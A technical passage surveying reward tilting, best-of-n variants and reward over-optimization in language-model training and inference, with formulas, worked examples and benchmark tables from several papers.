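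This target is almost a pass/fail filter, so its average selection bits are −log2 s, where s is the model's original success rate on the question. This gives 1 bit for a question the model answers correctly half the time, and 3 bits for one it answers correctly once in eight attempts. Much harder questions seldom contribute. If the model succeeds once in 100 attempts, 92% of groups contain no correct answer to learn from.

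Zhu and colleagues also trained a model with 7 billion parameters at other values of β. The table gives its accuracy in percent on two of the six mathematics benchmarks and on average:

| β | AMC 2023 | MATH-500 | Average of six |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 56.1 | 58.9 | 31.3 |
| 10 | 59.5 | 64.3 | 34.4 |
| 15 | 54.5 | 67.0 | 35.6 |
| 30 | 50.6 | 69.0 | 35.1 |

Even at β = 5, the target multiplies the odds of a correct answer by more than 10,000, so all four runs have almost the same target. The differences in their results must come from training, where a larger β makes the errors in the loss larger, so the small drop at β = 30 is not a sign of over-optimization.

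### What the length correction does to the target

The log-probability of an answer with 8,000 tokens is a sum of 8,000 terms, and in early attempts the gradients exploded. Zhu and colleagues fixed this by dividing both log-probabilities by the answer's length, |y|. Setting the new loss to zero and solving for q gives

q(y) = p0(y) · exp( |y| · (β·r(y) − log Z) )

The answer's length now multiplies the exponent. This hardly matters for wrong answers, which the target already excludes, but it favors longer correct ones. Suppose a quarter of the original model's answers are correct, half of them 500 tokens long and half 1,000. Simply filtering out wrong answers would leave the two lengths equally common. The corrected target gives the longer answers 70% of the draws, because every token of a correct answer raises its probability by the same factor. As with α-GFN, the side effect arises because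 outputs differ in length. Training stops far short of the ideal target, so the actual preference for long answers may be weak.

### Scores and variety

The baselines were the reinforcement learning algorithms REINFORCE++, PPO and GRPO, which scores each answer against others to the same question. The table gives average accuracy in percent on the mathematics benchmarks, accuracy on the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench, and a rating on problems from the competition site Codeforces. The programming results are for a different model with 7 billion parameters.

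| Method | Math, 32 billion parameters | Math, 7 billion parameters | LiveCodeBench | Codeforces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 22.7 | 23.0 | 30.7 | 887 |
| REINFORCE++ | 27.1 | 31.5 | 30.5 | 1,208 |
| PPO | 43.3 | 32.0 | 35.1 | 1,403 |
| GRPO | 38.3 | 32.5 | 32.8 | 1,314 |
| FlowRL | 48.4 | 35.6 | 37.4 | 1,549 |

FlowRL has the best average in every column, but it doesn't lead on every benchmark. With the larger model, PPO scored higher on the AIME 2024 competition problems (26.9% against 24.0%), and both PPO and GRPO scored higher on AMC 2023. GRPO training lowered that model's score on the Minerva benchmark from 27.0% to 19.0%, so the baselines may not have been as strong as they could have been.

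Matching a distribution also differs less from maximizing reward than it sounds, because GRPO's objective, as Zhu and colleagues write it, includes a KL penalty, and the ideal optimum of a KL-penalized objective is itself a tilt. The training procedure matters at least as much as the target. FlowRL reweights answers that an earlier version of the model wrote, and removing this step lowered the smaller model's average score from 35.6% to 26.7%, below all three baselines.

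Zhu and colleagues measured variety by having GPT-4o-mini rate sets of 16 answers to AIME problems, on a scale from 1 to 5, for how many different approaches they contained. FlowRL's score was nearly twice that of PPO, the most varied baseline. But even the larger FlowRL model solved fewer than a quarter of these problems, so much of the variety may be among wrong attempts. The share of LiveCodeBench problems for which at least one of 16 programs passes is a more useful measure. It rose from 49.5% before training to 56.3% with FlowRL, 54.5% with PPO and 52.3% with GRPO. PPO and GRPO, which maximize reward, therefore did not reduce the model's ability to find solutions, though FlowRL improved it more.

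Accuracy also gives a lower bound on the bits, using the coin formula for pass/fail rewards. At a sampling temperature of 1, FlowRL raised the smaller model's accuracy from 18.2% to 34.6%, which requires at least 0.11 bits per answer on average. PPO and GRPO required at least 0.08 bits. The true divergences could be many times larger, because training also changes the wording, format and length of answers.

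### Best-of-Poisson

Selection at inference leaves the model's weights alone. Khalaf and colleagues propose a variant of best-of-n called Best-of-Poisson. It draws a random number from a Poisson distribution with average μ, generates one answer more than that number, and keeps the answer with the highest reward. If u is an answer's percentile rank, the winner's rank has the density

(1 + μu) · exp(−μ(1 − u))

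Best-of-Poisson is very close to an exponential tilt of u. When both have the same average rank, Best-of-Poisson uses at most 0.007 nats (0.01 bits) more than the tilt.

Ordinary best-of-n, which samples in proportion to a power of the rank, is nearly as good. It exceeds the tilt by at most 0.034 bits, at n = 3. The practical advantage of the Poisson version is that μ can take any value, while best-of-n jumps from zero bits at n = 1 to 0.28 at n = 2.

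Khalaf and colleagues describe Best-of-Poisson as an inference-time approximation to RLHF, but RLHF tilts by the raw score. The two agree only if raw scores are uniformly distributed. With normally distributed scores, the RLHF tilt can multiply the probability of the best answers by an arbitrarily large factor, while Best-of-Poisson never multiplies any answer's probability by more than μ + 1.

### Finding the peak

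How strong should the tilt be when the reward is flawed? For an exponential tilt, the slope of average true quality as β rises is

covariance of true quality and reward, over the sampler's own draws

True quality stops rising when it is no longer correlated with reward among the answers the sampler produces, even if the two are well correlated under the reference. HedgeTune, a method from Khalaf and colleagues, takes a set of answers with both reward scores and true scores and searches numerically for the sampling strength at which the slope of true quality against strength is zero.

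For the reward model that Yano and colleagues measured on grade-school arithmetic, the best β is 0.91 if the scores are normally distributed. At that β, correct and wrong draws have the same average score, 5.9. If half of the reference model's answers are correct, accuracy at that β is 80%, which takes only 1.8 bits of selection. By 8.6 bits, accuracy falls back to 50%.

Khalaf and colleagues also state a theorem that any bounded measure of true quality has at most one turning point as selection gets stronger. The theorem is false as stated. Suppose an answer is good if its reward is in the top 10% but not the top 1%, or if it is in the top 0.01%, and bad otherwise. Best-of-n then returns a good answer 9% of the time at n = 1, 71% at n = 25, 10% at n = 1,000 and almost always at n = 100,000. For best-of-n and exponential tilts, the conclusion does hold if true quality rises and then falls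 only once as reward rank increases. Otherwise, HedgeTune may stop at a peak that is not the highest.

The researchers tested the method on two kinds of reward. In the simpler experiment, a small Pythia language model wrote 60,000 summaries of one Reddit post, and the researchers reversed the ordering of the top 5% to 20% of reward scores. As the number of samples increased to 1,000, or 8.5 bits, the true reward rose and then fell. One remedy was soft best-of-n, which draws from the n candidates with probability proportional to exp(λ·r) instead of always taking the top one. With only the top 5% reversed, soft best-of-n with a well-chosen λ gave about 10% more true reward than best-of-n from around 50 samples, or 4.2 bits.

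The more realistic experiment follows a 2022 design by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton, who trained proxy reward models on labels from a fixed "gold" reward model and found that optimizing against a proxy first raised the gold score and then lowered it. Khalaf and colleagues used AlpacaRM, a reward model trained on human preferences, as the gold model. They trained proxies with 44 million parameters on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons, with or without errors in a quarter of the labels. A Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters generated 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts, enough for up to 12.2 bits of selection.

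In some runs, true quality rose to a peak and then fell as n grew. In others, it declined from the first extra sample, so it was best not to select at all. In a few, it declined or stayed flat and then improved at large n. Noisy labels and smaller training sets made it more common for quality to rise and then fall. After quality peaked, tuned soft best-of-n could keep it near its maximum as n grew.

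### Tempering and tilting together

A tilt has one adjustable exponent, on the reward. Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, add a second, on the original model's probability:

q(y) proportional to p0(y)^α · exp(β·r(y))

Setting α = 1 gives the ordinary tilt. A larger α gives more weight to answers that are already likely under the model, and at α = 0 the model's probabilities have no effect. The formula extends to several models and reward models, each with its own weight. The researchers call this combination a sharpened logarithmic opinion pool, or SLOP.

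They first tested it on ScienceQA, a set of multiple-choice questions with images. They built an artificial reward model whose accuracy they could set, and fitted the weights α and β on 200 questions. Without the reward model, LLaVA-1.5-7B answered 63.4% of questions correctly when sampled and 66.1% when it always gave its most likely answer. Combining LLaVA with the reward generally beat using either alone. When the reward was right less than about 40% of the time, roughly the rate of random guessing, the best β was negative, because the reward then mostly pointed to wrong answers. With β restricted to zero or more, accuracy fell back to that of LLaVA alone.

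Bayes' rule explains the change of sign. Suppose the reward picks one of k options and is right with probability a, its mistakes are random, and the model's probabilities are accurate. The odds of the chosen option should then be multiplied by a(k − 1)/(1 − a), so the best ratio of β to α is the logarithm of that factor. With four options and a reward that is right 80% of the time, the ratio is ln 12, or about 2.5. The logarithm is zero at chance accuracy, where the factor is 1, and negative below it.

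This also clarifies what goes wrong in over-optimization, where raising β without limit while α stays at 1 means relying on the reward and ignoring the model. Raising both in the right proportion strengthens selection without that imbalance. Wang and colleagues show that accuracy on two-option questions then keeps rising toward a limit as the weights grow together, assuming that the models' log-odds in favor of the correct answer are jointly normal. When each model's log-odds have a mean and standard deviation of 1, the limit is 84% for a single model and 97.7% for four independent ones. If the four have a correlation of 0.5, it is only 90%, because they tend to make the same mistakes.

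The second test used grade-school word problems from the GSM8K benchmark. One small model wrote up to 200 answers, or 6.2 bits of best-of-n selection. Four models, including the writer, then scored each answer by its average log-probability per token. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over runs with 20 to 200 candidates:

| Model that writes the answers | One sample | Strongest best-of-n baseline | Sampling from SLOP | Highest SLOP score |
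|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 43.7 | 59.4 | 60.1 | 62.8 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 44.1 | 63.2 | 64.2 | 66.0 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 63.6 | 75.5 | 76.1 | 76.9 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.5 | 84.5 | 83.9 | 84.3 |

Wang and colleagues found that SLOP tended to keep improving as the number of candidates grew. Much of the gain probably comes from using a strong model to score weaker models' answers. When Gemma generated the answers, the fitted weights were 34 for Phi, the strongest model, and about zero for Gemma. When Phi generated the answers, no method helped much.

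### A pessimistic alternative to best-of-n

Fitting weights requires some correct answers. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* looks for a selection rule that can use more samples without doing harm. Let ε be the root-mean-square error of the reward under the reference. For best-of-n, the bound on lost quality has a part that shrinks in proportion to 1/n and a part that grows as

ε · √n

The second part comes from the worst arrangement of errors. If all the error is concentrated in 1/n of the reference's answers, each of those answers can be wrong by ε·√n, and best-of-n often picks one of them. The possible loss doubles each time n quadruples, which adds 2 worst-case bits. With ε = 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, the possible loss reaches 0.9 at n = 8,192, ignoring constants.

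The proposed rule draws each answer with probability proportional to

p0(y) · max(0, r(y) − cutoff)

This method is proportional sampling with exponent 1 above a cutoff, the same form that a penalty on the Rényi divergence of order 2 produces. A penalty weight w sets the cutoff, and the number of samples affects only how closely the method approximates its target. More computation therefore cannot make the selection stronger than chosen. For rewards between 0 and 1 and w = 0.1, no answer becomes more than about 10 times as likely, so a modest number of draws is enough. Rejection sampling from an exponential tilt with the same penalty weight can take about 22,000 draws.

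In the experiments, each model wrote 20,000 answers per question. With OASST, the smallest of four reward models, best-of-n accuracy on GSM8K first rose with n and then fell, while the pessimistic rule kept improving. The table gives the change in accuracy for the model Phi-3-Mini at n = 8,192, or 11.6 average selection bits for best-of-n:

| Reward model | Parameters | Best-of-n | Pessimistic rule |
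|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | 1.4 billion | −5.6% | +0.9% |
| GEMMA-RM | 2 billion | +4.1% | +5.6% |
| LLAMA-RM | 3 billion | +12.1% | +12.0% |
| ARMO-RM | 7 billion | +13.1% | +12.4% |

A better reward model helped far more than a better selection rule, and the rules did about equally well with the two largest reward models. The comparison favors the pessimistic rule, because the researchers tuned its penalty weight but held n at its maximum.

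### Temperature on tokens and exponents on whole texts

Lowering a language model's temperature to 1/α raises each next-token probability to the power α and rescales the results to add up to one. Because this rescaling happens separately at each token, the effect differs from raising the probability of the whole text to the power α.

Suppose that the first token is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4. After A, ten continuations are equally likely, while B has only one. The model therefore produces each text starting with A 6% of the time and the text starting with B 40% of the time. With α = 2:

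- On whole texts, the weights are 10 × 0.06² = 0.036 for A and 0.4² = 0.16 for B, so B gets 82% of the draws.
- On tokens, the first step has weights of 0.6² = 0.36 and 0.4² = 0.16, so A gets 69% and B only 31%.

The same exponent moves the model in opposite directions when applied to whole texts and to tokens. The amount of selection also differs greatly, at 0.53 bits on whole texts and 0.026 bits on tokens. Lowering the token temperature made the average text less likely under the original model, because it favors A. Arnold and colleagues observed the same odd effect in real models.

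Token temperature goes wrong because it looks only one step ahead. To sample correctly one token at a time, the model must weight each choice by everything that could follow it. For a reward tilt, the right weight is the look-ahead value of the text so far, V: the average of exp(β·r) over all continuations that the original model might write. The next token then has probability

p0(token) · V(text with the token) / V(text so far)

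Calculating V exactly is infeasible for long texts. The two kinds of exponent don't differ when an answer has only one token, so Wang and colleagues could sample exactly from the combined distribution on ScienceQA.

Real systems estimate V with a model that scores unfinished answers. Zhu and Lu (2026), in *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling*, work out how accurate this model has to be. They measure its error with the Bellman error, which compares the estimated value of an unfinished answer with the average estimated value one step later. If this error shrinks at least as fast as 1/T for answers with T steps, the time needed to sample from the tilt grows as a power of T instead of exponentially.

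The 1/T matters because errors in the same direction multiply across steps. If each of 100 steps is off by a factor of 1 + ε, the combined error is a factor of nearly 14,000 (13.8 bits) for ε = 0.1 and 2.7 (1.4 bits) for ε = 0.01.

Sequential Monte Carlo achieves this by keeping many unfinished answers at once, copying the promising ones and dropping the others. Zhu and Lu prove that following a single unfinished answer without any correction cannot get arbitrarily close to the tilt unless the value estimates are perfect. Their result concerns only how much computation sampling takes, and if the final reward is wrong, efficient sampling reaches the wrong target faster.

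### Light tails and early peaks

Measured reward scores mostly look light-tailed, but light tails did not protect these systems, whose errors may not be independent of true value. Best-of-n uses only the ranks of the scores, so the tail of the score cannot matter by itself. The outcome depends on how many of the highest-ranked answers are good.

| Experiment | Reward | Strongest selection | True quality |
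|---|---|---|---|
| Khalaf and colleagues, one post | Reversed at the top | 8.5 bits | Rose, then fell |
| Khalaf and colleagues, 800 prompts | Trained, 44 million parameters | 12.2 bits | Differed by run, sometimes falling from the start |
| *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, GSM8K | OASST | 11.6 bits | Rose, then fell |
| Wang and colleagues, GSM8K | Pool of four models | 6.2 bits | Tended to keep rising |

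Quality eventually fell in these experiments, although it never should if errors are independent and light-tailed and the true value is unbounded. Some peaks came well before the 14.4 bits that OpenAI reported as typical for its reinforcement learning. Such early peaks are much less surprising if scores vary more among wrong answers than among correct ones. In the arithmetic example, this difference alone put the peak at 1.8 bits.

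Zhu and colleagues avoided most of this problem by checking final answers instead of using a learned reward. A checker can still accept a right answer with faulty reasoning, and this error would not show up in the accuracy scores.

### From the laboratory to deployed models

OpenAI's figure is for models from 2022 or earlier on tasks such as summarization, and it is unclear how to apply it to current systems. FlowRL allows answers of up to 8,192 tokens. Over an answer that long, 14.4 bits averages less than 0.002 bits per token, and a slight change of style could produce that much divergence. The total KL divergence for a long answer may therefore be a poor measure of how strongly training selected for reward. Deployed models have also usually been trained in several stages with different rewards, so the divergence depends on which earlier model serves as the reference.

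The answer-generating models in these experiments had 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. Larger reward models reduced over-optimization on GSM8K, but a more capable answer-generating model may make errors that a small one never would, and the experiments do not show which effect is stronger.

The experiments also had a measure of true quality to tune against, either an answer key or a gold reward model. Most requests to a deployed model have neither, and a gold reward model can be wrong. Even with reliable labels, a small calibration set reveals little about rare failures. If one answer in 10,000 does serious harm, a set of 200 calibration answers has a 98% chance of including no such answer.
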